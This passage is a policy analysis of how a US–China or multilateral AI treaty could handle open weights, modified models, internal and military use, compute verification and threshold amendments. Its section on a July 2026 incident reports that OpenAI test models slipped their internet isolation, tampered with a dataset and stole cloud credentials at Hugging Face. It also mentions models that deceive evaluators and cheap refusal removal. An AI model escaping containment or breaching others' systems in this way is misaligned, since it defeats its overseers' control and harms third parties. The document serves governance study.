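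DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). This suggests that the authorities see registration as a requirement for publishing weights. Registration gives them notice of a release, and the proposed licences would also let them refuse it.

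Beijing can also make its wishes known without a rule. In July officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In November Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen without the weights, and Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's hacking abilities before publication. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, since a developer that keeps its best model's weights private can charge for access. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

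In June the United States restricted access to hosted models, whereas China proposes to restrict the transfer of weights but not hosted access. If they agreed only to "control access to advanced models", each could claim to be doing so already.

### One model in four places

Responsibility gets harder to trace after a model's weights are published, because other developers build on them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives several examples. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but people found from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

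Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights worldwide. A Japanese company trains it further and posts its own version on an American website, and a criminal in France downloads that version and uses it to break into a hospital's computers.

In Europe, the Chinese company that developed the model is its provider, and it has the duties for systemic risk unless it can rebut the presumption that the model poses such a risk. It might try to avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that still built the model into a product for the European market would then become the provider and be responsible for a model it had not trained.

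*The modifier.* The Commission's one-third rule, under which a large enough change makes the modifier a provider too, puts the limit for this model at:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

If the Japanese company uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to improve the model's Japanese, that is less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and the company does not become a provider. If it uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes a provider, but its documentation can be limited to what it changed. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the 10^25 threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For this model, that would be two thirds lower than the limit that would apply if the developer disclosed the original compute.

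The rule works fairly well for dividing up paperwork, but it is a bad test of danger because removing a model's refusals takes far too little compute to trigger it. A treaty's test should depend on what the change does. The treaty could treat anyone who publishes a modified version above the capability ceiling as that version's developer, however little compute the change took. US senator Mark Warner has proposed another approach, a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls.

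Whether the modifier's country has joined the treaty also matters. If Japan had not joined the treaty, no state would have promised anything about the Japanese version, and China could fairly say that it had promised only to supervise Chinese developers.

A website that stores a model's file is not the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, which treat whoever uploaded it as the provider. European law generally shields such sites from liability for illegal material until they learn about it and fail to act. A cloud company that runs the model for customers has more control over how those customers use it. In China, a company that offered the model to the public in this way would also have to file before launch, a duty the original developer may not have had.

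Someone who uses a model to break into a computer system answers for it under ordinary criminal law, if the police can find him. The June executive order tells American prosecutors to give priority to such cases. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. International law does not generally attribute a private hacker's acts to a state unless the state directed or controlled them. But it expects the state itself not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states.

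### Trying hard enough, or guaranteeing the outcome

A treaty could require each state to guarantee that no weights above the ceiling will become public from its territory. Or it could require due diligence, meaning that the state must do what can reasonably be expected of it to prevent publication.

International courts have worked out the second kind of duty in some detail. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. The chamber interpreted the states' duty to "ensure" that the companies followed the rules as a duty to make the best possible efforts, not to achieve compliance in every case. A sponsoring state had to pass laws and enforce them, and could not rely on a contract with the company instead. More dangerous activities required greater care, and the level required could change with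 scientific knowledge.

The two duties lead to different results when a model's weights become public:

| What happened | Guarantee of result | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no power over release, and a company publishes | Breach | Breach |
| A company publishes in defiance of a ban | Breach | Breach only if the state enforced the ban carelessly |
| A thief posts weights that the company had protected well, under rules the state enforced | Breach | No breach |
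| State testers miss a dangerous ability that competent testers could not have found | Breach | No breach |

A guarantee is easier for the other side to check, because anyone can see whether a file is public. But few governments would accept liability for every theft or unauthorized release by an employee, and those that did would have a strong reason to hide leaks. Due diligence is more realistic, but the other side has to judge the state's laws, tests and enforcement, which are much harder to observe.

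The United States would need a statute to meet even the lighter duty. Its officials can ask for a test but can't require one if a company declines, and under the seabed chamber's reasoning the White House accord would not make up for that. If China adopted its draft, it would register every open release and license the largest models, so it couldn't easily claim later that it didn't know about a release. The EU has the law, but would have to show that it uses it in time and can stop a European company from publishing outside Europe.

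A treaty can combine a duty to guarantee results with a duty of due diligence. States can guarantee what they fully control: passing a law by a fixed date, withholding models developed in government laboratories, and warning the other parties within a day of learning about a leak. They would owe due diligence for what companies and criminals do. The text should then list the minimum steps, such as notice before publication, a test of the model with its refusals removed, and a power to stop the release. Otherwise each government will decide how much effort was reasonable, probably after the weights have already been released or leaked.

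## Which uses fall outside rules written for the market?

A state could supervise every publication of weights and still miss a model that nobody publishes or sells. Product law mostly accepts this gap because a product such as a toaster can't harm customers before they have it, so officials check products when they go on sale. The EU's AI Act grew out of product law. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available commercially in the Union, whether paid or free.

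A developer can do a great deal with an AI model before selling it or offering it to the public. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's finding in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. In that time a company's staff can have a model write software, look for flaws in other people's systems or help to design its successor. An army may use a model for years without anyone ever offering it for sale. A rule triggered by sale or public service therefore applies late to some of these models and never to others.

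### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight Chinese model to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. CyberScoop reports that at Hugging Face, the models tampered with a dataset so that one of the site's machines would run their code, and eventually stole cloud credentials.

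GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a research model of similar size did most of it. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) called it an internal prototype that it had never intended to release, and said that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model. Much of this account comes from OpenAI, although two independent research firms published their own reports in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

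A limit on publishing dangerous models would have made no difference, because OpenAI published nothing. Prosecutors can use ordinary computer-crime law after a break-in, but that law doesn't require anyone to inspect a test beforehand. If states want an agreement to cover models that escape their developers' control, it has to apply while the developer is still testing them.

### Research and testing

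Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* justifies the exclusion on grounds of innovation and the freedom of science. The exclusion also makes practical sense because developers can't find out whether a model is dangerous without running it, so a law that required proof of safety before any test would be impossible to obey.

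The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the July breach probably wouldn't count as such testing. The Act uses the phrase for trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay isolated.

If a model with systemic risk reaches the European market, its provider must assess and reduce the risks over the model's whole life, including its development, so testing the model can fall under the Act. But if a company never sells a prototype, and using it internally doesn't count as putting it on the market, the prototype stays in the pre-market period indefinitely. A provider could then have duties for the commercial model in a test but none for a more dangerous prototype running beside it.

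Article 2(6) has a narrower exclusion, which lasts for a model's whole life. It covers a system or model built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Any other system used for research stays within the Act, according to the same recital on AI Act Explorer, so a general-purpose model does not qualify just because chemists use it.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or improve its production falls into a separate category with fewer exemptions. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively so they can study deception would count as scientific research, but a model built to make the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

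Neither size nor purpose settles every case. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and that a learning method discovered in basic research may end up in next year's product. A treaty could still adapt the tonne limit by exempting research that uses less than a set amount of training compute and runs on isolated machines. University laboratories would rarely reach such a limit, while a prototype as large as OpenAI's would exceed it.

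Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, reproduced in Rotenberg (2025), *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use" unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hacking test that might expose strangers' data would therefore seem to fall under the convention. But someone has to judge the risk before the test starts, and a developer that trusts the isolation of its test environment will conclude that the test can't affect anyone.

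### A company's own use

A developer might finish testing a model and give it to its own engineers instead of selling it. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act would then apply, and sets out both readings.

On a narrow reading, Article 2(1)(a) does not cover a company that keeps a general-purpose model to itself. The clause covers providers that place such models on the market, and in ordinary language that company has not done so. The same clause covers AI *systems*, meaning models combined with other components such as software and an interface, when a provider either places them on the market or puts them into service. The drafters included only the first of these triggers for models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

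Under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, a provider puts a system into service if it supplies it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Internal use usually involves such a system, because a model needs other software to open files and run programs. On a broad reading, a company that gave its staff in Paris a coding agent built on its own model would have placed that model on the market without selling anything.

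Pistillo finds this route more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's own use, which would almost erase the difference between the two triggers. He also finds it odd that, under the narrow reading, the Act could cover a company's internal use of a modest specialised system but not its internal use of a far more capable general-purpose model.

The broad reading is more convincing for models that do a company's daily work, but it depends heavily on a recital. European courts use recitals to interpret a law, not to override it. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission describes the duties' scope similarly. An agent that maintains a commercial chatbot is probably essential to a service, but a prototype that a few researchers are studying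 probably is not.

Where a model is used also matters. An American company that uses a model only in California has not supplied it for use in the Union. The Act can apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the Union, for example when engineers in a Dublin office work from its results. A company that wanted to avoid the Act could keep those results outside the Union.

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it almost certainly covered OpenAI, so such a duty doesn't guarantee that a company will contain its models.

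Part of the reason may be that SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company could take the duty seriously and still expect a hacking test to cause much less harm than that. Testing a prototype also may not count as using it.

An agreement between states could avoid disputes over what "market" means by starting its duties when a training run reaches a certain size. MIRI's draft treaty works this way because it restricts training itself. A rule for internal use would then need to set minimum precautions, such as keeping test machines off the internet and reporting any escape.

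### Services that the public can't use

China regulates public AI services mainly through its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could keep a model for its own engineers, or serve only customers abroad, without coming under the measures.

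When a company offers a public service, its duties also cover training, including how workers label the data. These duties still apply only because the company offers the service. Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express that this approach gives officials an identifiable company to hold responsible, but works less well for agents that act on their own.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes much closer to covering the events of July. In it, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments and improve themselves. The framework asks developers to validate safety during training, even for models the public will never use. But it is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to stay in a laboratory while training continues.

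On 1 September China's cyberspace regulator also called for vigilance about advanced models that bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them. TC260 published a guide to using agents safely in July and began consulting on a guide to developing them on 18 September. Neither guide is a mandatory standard.

China's binding rules would therefore probably miss a breach like OpenAI's, although its guidance describes one quite closely. The guidance should help negotiators, because if Washington proposed to cover models that break out of tests, it could use language a Chinese standards body has already published. Beijing could then hardly object that the danger was an American invention. Making the guidance binding would still mean giving up the public-service trigger for this purpose.

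### Armies and security services

The AI Act does not apply to systems in so far as people market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the clause, Article 2(3), which covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. If a company sells one image-recognition system to an air force and to airports, the Act still covers the airports' use. The exclusion also mentions only systems, not models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model across Europe keeps its duties even if a defence ministry is among the customers. A model that the ministry trains for itself is outside the Act.

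The Council of Europe's convention has two such exclusions. Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase the drafters took from the organisation's founding statute, which leaves defence to others. Article 3(2) lets a state leave out activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but the state is still expected to respect international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions.

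The convention's phrase "related to" is looser than "exclusively", but its explanatory report narrows it. The convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption, which is a little too strong because the exemption requires states to meet their human-rights obligations. But states already had those obligations, so a government that invokes the clause escapes most of what the convention would have added.

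It is also hard to tell where national security ends. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the EU's clause gives too little attention to how hard it is to separate national security from public security, and that it contradicts earlier European case law. Suppose an intelligence service uses software on a railway station's cameras to find a terrorist suspect, and the police use the same software the next day to find a pickpocket. The Act would cover only the second use, and only the people operating the software may know that its use has changed.

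### What Trump and Xi are supposed to have agreed

These texts do not cover military systems. The closest thing to a US-Chinese rule on them is an understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. No written statement from the meeting included it. Bessent gave three versions of it in one television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). In another, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

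These versions permit different things:

| Case | Humans in "any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed, unless this is "major" | Allowed, unless this is "major" |
| A commander launches a hundred drones, which choose their own targets | Forbidden if each choice is a decision | Forbidden if the attack is "major" | Allowed |
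| An officer approves each target that a model proposes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first version would forbid defences that navies have relied on for decades, because nobody has time to approve each shot at a missile. Bessent may have added "major" for that reason, or he may have been speaking loosely. An attack could be major because of the number of people killed, the weapon used or the risk of escalation. A cyber operation that shut down a power grid without killing anyone might or might not qualify.

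"Involved" could mean very little. If a model proposes 200 targets in a day and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each, he finishes in about 67 minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios would help the two governments choose a definition.

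"Autonomous" is no clearer. Under the definition China proposed in 2018, a weapon with an off switch would not be autonomous.

An earlier understanding was easier to interpret. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Control" also needs a definition, but each side knows what a nuclear weapon is and roughly who may order its use. Negotiators could extend that approach by listing specific decisions, such as whether to attack the other side's early-warning satellites, instead of trying to define "major".

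Even with good definitions, the November understanding would cover only how armies use AI in decisions. It would not govern the models they train, how they test them or how well they guard the weights.

### Why governments want a military exclusion

A government has good reason to keep the details of military AI secret. If an enemy learns that a targeting model misclassifies certain decoys as tanks, it will build those decoys. A foreign inspector who tested the model thoroughly would find such weaknesses.

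The EU also had a constitutional reason. Its founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and AI Act Explorer's *Recital 24* cites that provision and the role of public international law in military matters. This is a good argument about which institution should make the rules, but it gives no reason why two sovereign states negotiating directly, with authority over their own armies, would have to leave military models out.

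States also have to be persuaded to sign, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exclusions as the usual compromise needed to satisfy several nations. That compromise may have been acceptable for a human-rights treaty, which can still protect people from a biased welfare system or an unfair hiring program. But an agreement about the most capable models that excluded armies would leave out much of what each side fears in the other.

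A defence exemption would also give states a reason to relabel commercial training as defence work. Suppose two states ban training above 10^25 FLOP except for defence. A company wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so its government gives it a defence contract. When the model is finished, the army and the company each have a copy, and the company can offer the model to other customers. A treaty could apply the full rules as soon as anyone used such a model for another purpose, but the other government would have to find out about that use.

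Human-rights law offers an alternative to excluding security altogether. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) objected to a blanket exclusion while states were negotiating the convention. It pointed out that treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights keep security matters within their scope and allow restrictions that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. An AI agreement could similarly count military models towards its limits while letting governments withhold their purpose. A defence ministry might report the compute used in a training run without revealing whether the model would plan supply routes or choose targets.

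Limits on how an army uses a model would be much harder to enforce. Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI while it is in use, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. If he is right, a promise about battlefield use would depend largely on trust, and negotiators who want to restrain military AI would do better to focus on training and chips.

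### Exempting a joint laboratory

Some proposals would exempt one institution from limits that bind everyone else, including armies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), a single secure laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. A moratorium would stop such work elsewhere. Miotti also helped write a draft treaty for a global cap on compute, but it does not include the laboratory.

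The exemption would make a strict cap easier to accept, because member states would not have to give up the possible benefits of more capable models. It would also weaken the motive to race, if every important state belonged to the laboratory and trusted the others not to run a second one in secret. The weights are also easier to guard at one site than at ten companies.

Critics object that the reason for the cap undermines the exemption. If states ban training above a certain amount because nobody knows how to control the resulting models, an international staff doesn't know either. If the staff could train such models safely, governments would ask why their own hospitals and armies may not do the same. A ban without exceptions is also easier to justify to a state that has to give something up, because nobody else gets what that state is denied.

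A joint laboratory is a reasonable answer to the fear that one country or company will use advanced AI against the rest. It protects far less against a model escaping its test environment, as OpenAI's did despite the company's controls and experience. States that worry about both could let the laboratory exceed the cap in small steps, with tests at each level before moving to the next, and let any member stop the next step. They would also have to decide who may take a finished model home. If every member received the weights, the exemption would give the model to the armies that the cap was supposed to restrain.

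## Who checks compliance, settles doubtful cases and changes the definition?

A joint laboratory would be easy to inspect because all of its training would happen at one site. Most agreements, though, would cover models that companies train in their own data centres. The evidence a foreign government needs would then depend on how the agreement defines those models. To check a compute limit, the government would need chip counts, electricity data and training logs. It would need access to the model to check a capability limit, and company accounts to check a revenue limit.

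### Evidence for each measure

A capability ceiling on published weights is the easiest limit to check, but only after release. Public weights are less useful for checking a compute limit, because they show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on.

Checking a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) distinguishes several levels of access. At the lowest, an auditor sends requests like any other customer. At the highest, the auditor can read the model's weights, watch its internal calculations and train it further, which is how testers remove refusals. The paper cites a recommendation to leave tests for critical risks to public bodies whose staff have security clearance. Since few governments would clear a rival's staff, each side would probably have to accept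 the other's results.

Revenue is simpler to check because accountants already audit it. California's $500 million test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, according to the National Law Review. The drawback is that a company that passes $500 million in February 2027 takes on the heavier duties only in January 2028, and it could publish several models before then.

Existing laws rely on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing, and found no independent technical way to confirm reported compute or detect unreported training runs. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but the training logs it would examine still come from the developer. An earlier version of California's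 SB 53 included independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025).

### Which hardware checks are ready?

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI through its hardware. The ratings are one engineer's interpretation of published work. Different versions of some methods fall into different groups.

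| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, electricity monitoring, trade data, physical inspection |
| Near term | Registers of chips, software that locates chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically |

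The methods in the first row can reveal a large data centre but can't give an exact total. By the earlier estimate, a developer needs about 29,000 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which an electricity company would certainly notice. The company couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were being used for training or climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

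Cloud companies know more, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that classifies work from such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a training job into smaller runs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have gone unnoticed as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Providers would have to compare their records to catch this, and they would still miss companies that train on their own chips.

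Locating chips is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. This method would help show whether chips had left the country that declared them, but not what they were computing.

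Only methods in the third row would confirm a compute total directly. In one of them, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches the second copy. Nobody has yet made this secure and efficient enough for the largest runs. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for their own operations, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

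Ansari thinks tampering with such devices should leave traces, but doesn't think it must be impossible. Suppose a state alters 5 per cent of the chips in a large data centre and inspectors examine 60 chosen at random. If they can recognise any altered chip they examine, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent.

Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop counters, and it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. If work began in 2027, enough chips would therefore have counters between about 2032 and 2035. Governments can impose such a design because very few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari expects that advantage to last until between 2032 and 2036. An agreement signed before enough chips have counters would have to depend on declarations, inspections and what intelligence agencies find out. That may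 be enough to catch a secret data centre, but probably not a declared one that exceeds its limit by 20 per cent.

### Who decides a doubtful case?

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circle. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that, on a literal reading of the agreement, the missile was never in orbit. Nobody had the authority to rule otherwise, and the Soviet Union did not accept a ban on "fractional orbital missiles" until 1979.

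An AI agreement would produce doubtful cases much more often. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate training data counts. A developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write some of the training text. The treaty covers the new model only if the second amount counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

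If the company decides, it will presumably choose the lower figure, and outsiders may never hear of the question. California largely leaves this judgement to developers, though employees who object provide some safeguard. From 2027, section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of employees' reports. The summary must be anonymous and omit trade secrets, so a foreign government would learn little from it about any particular model.

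Compliance checks and doubtful cases can be left to a national authority or, in the EU, to the European Commission, which can press companies for answers. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A panel of 60 scientists advises it. Such a body can build expertise and decide similar cases alike, but a rival government has no reason to trust it to judge a domestic company.

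National courts can also overrule the authority. The Institute for Law & AI gives an American example. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading and would choose the better reading themselves. If two countries copied the same definition of a frontier model into their laws, their courts could therefore give it different meanings, even if neither government wanted that. Congress can reduce the risk by explicitly giving an agency the power to define the term.

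The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had a joint commission in which American and Soviet delegations met privately to discuss ambiguous cases. In 1978 they agreed on what counted as testing a component "in an ABM mode", which the treaty had not defined. But they could not settle a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites discovered in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, but it exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union claimed this exemption and did not admit the violation until 1989.

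A commission of this kind can act only when both delegations agree. It could probably settle the question about generated data while no company in either country was near the threshold. Once a large training run depended on the answer, one side would have a reason to delay the decision.

An international body can investigate without the accused state's agreement in each case, if the treaty gives it that power in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a short-notice inspection of another's territory. No party did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would harm the accuser diplomatically. Routine visits involve no accusation and would probably suit data centres better.

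### A treaty that relies on safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these arrangements in their proposed conditional AI safety treaty. It would allow development above a compute threshold only if auditors found the risk acceptable. The main auditors would be government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, working as an international network.

The institutes would also set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. They could add other measures if compute proved too crude. The proposal doesn't give a figure for the threshold, and the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so states would sign without knowing whether the treaty covered a handful of companies or hundreds.

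A developer above the threshold would face three audits. The institutes would test the model during development, at intervals they chose, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could examine how well the developer protects its weights and how it manages risk, including whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and has no exemption for a joint international laboratory.

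If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused, and only governments could enforce the pause.

The developer must convince the institutes that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The British institute has warned that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so a strict reading of the condition would stop every model above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers could present a structured argument that the risk is below a set level, as in other dangerous industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. No comparable data exist for AI, so the institutes would have to use judgement.

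The institutes might also disagree, and the proposal has no voting rule. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its findings. In 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. China would have to choose or create an official institute before it could take part on equal terms.

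### How existing rules change their definitions

Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, so the procedure for changing them matters nearly as much as the initial figure. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers given to it by the legislature. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult national experts. The change then takes effect without a vote unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments.

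The Commission has been slow to use this power. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Meanwhile, the EU changed other parts of the AI Act by passing a new law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Parliament approved a compromise on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the law took effect on 27 July (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The process took just over eight months, which is fast for a full legislative procedure.

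California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53. It removed a provision from an earlier version that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Any change then requires both houses to pass a bill, which normally takes effect the following January.

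American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review can add months for important rules. An agency can skip steps if it has good cause. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security did this when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. If an updated treaty definition needed such a rule to take effect in the United States, this delay would add to the international delay.

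The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for changing its rules than most treaties. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical they already control through an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

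Adding a new family of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one for hydrofluorocarbons in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. An AI treaty with the same division between adjustments and amendments would let the parties quickly lower a compute limit, but not quickly replace compute with a capability test.

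The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for changing its lists of chemicals and its main text. For a list change, the head of the treaty's organisation has up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved and takes effect 180 days after formal notice. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

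In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. Because of an objection, the proposal had to go to the conference of member states, which approved it in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. Changing the convention's main text is much harder, because one negative vote blocks an amendment and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

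### A line that moves two years late

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a particular dangerous ability in January 2027, and a treaty puts its limit there. The compute needed then falls threefold a year, the estimate that MIRI cites. By January 2029 it is

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If an amendment takes those two years, the old threshold would allow models that reach the ability with as little as a ninth of the permitted compute. A model trained just below 10^26 in January 2029 would be as capable as one that needed about 9 × 10^26 two years earlier. That factor of 9 would be about 3 at the slow end of Epoch AI's range for the yearly fall in required compute, and about 28 at the fast end.

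Negotiators can make the effects of the delay worse by proposing a threshold that is correct on the day they write it, because it will be nine times too high when the amendment takes effect. If the next amendment takes just as long, the threshold will be 81 times too high by the time it is replaced.

The procedures described above would allow the following falls, again at a factor of three a year:

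| Procedure | Approximate delay | Fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
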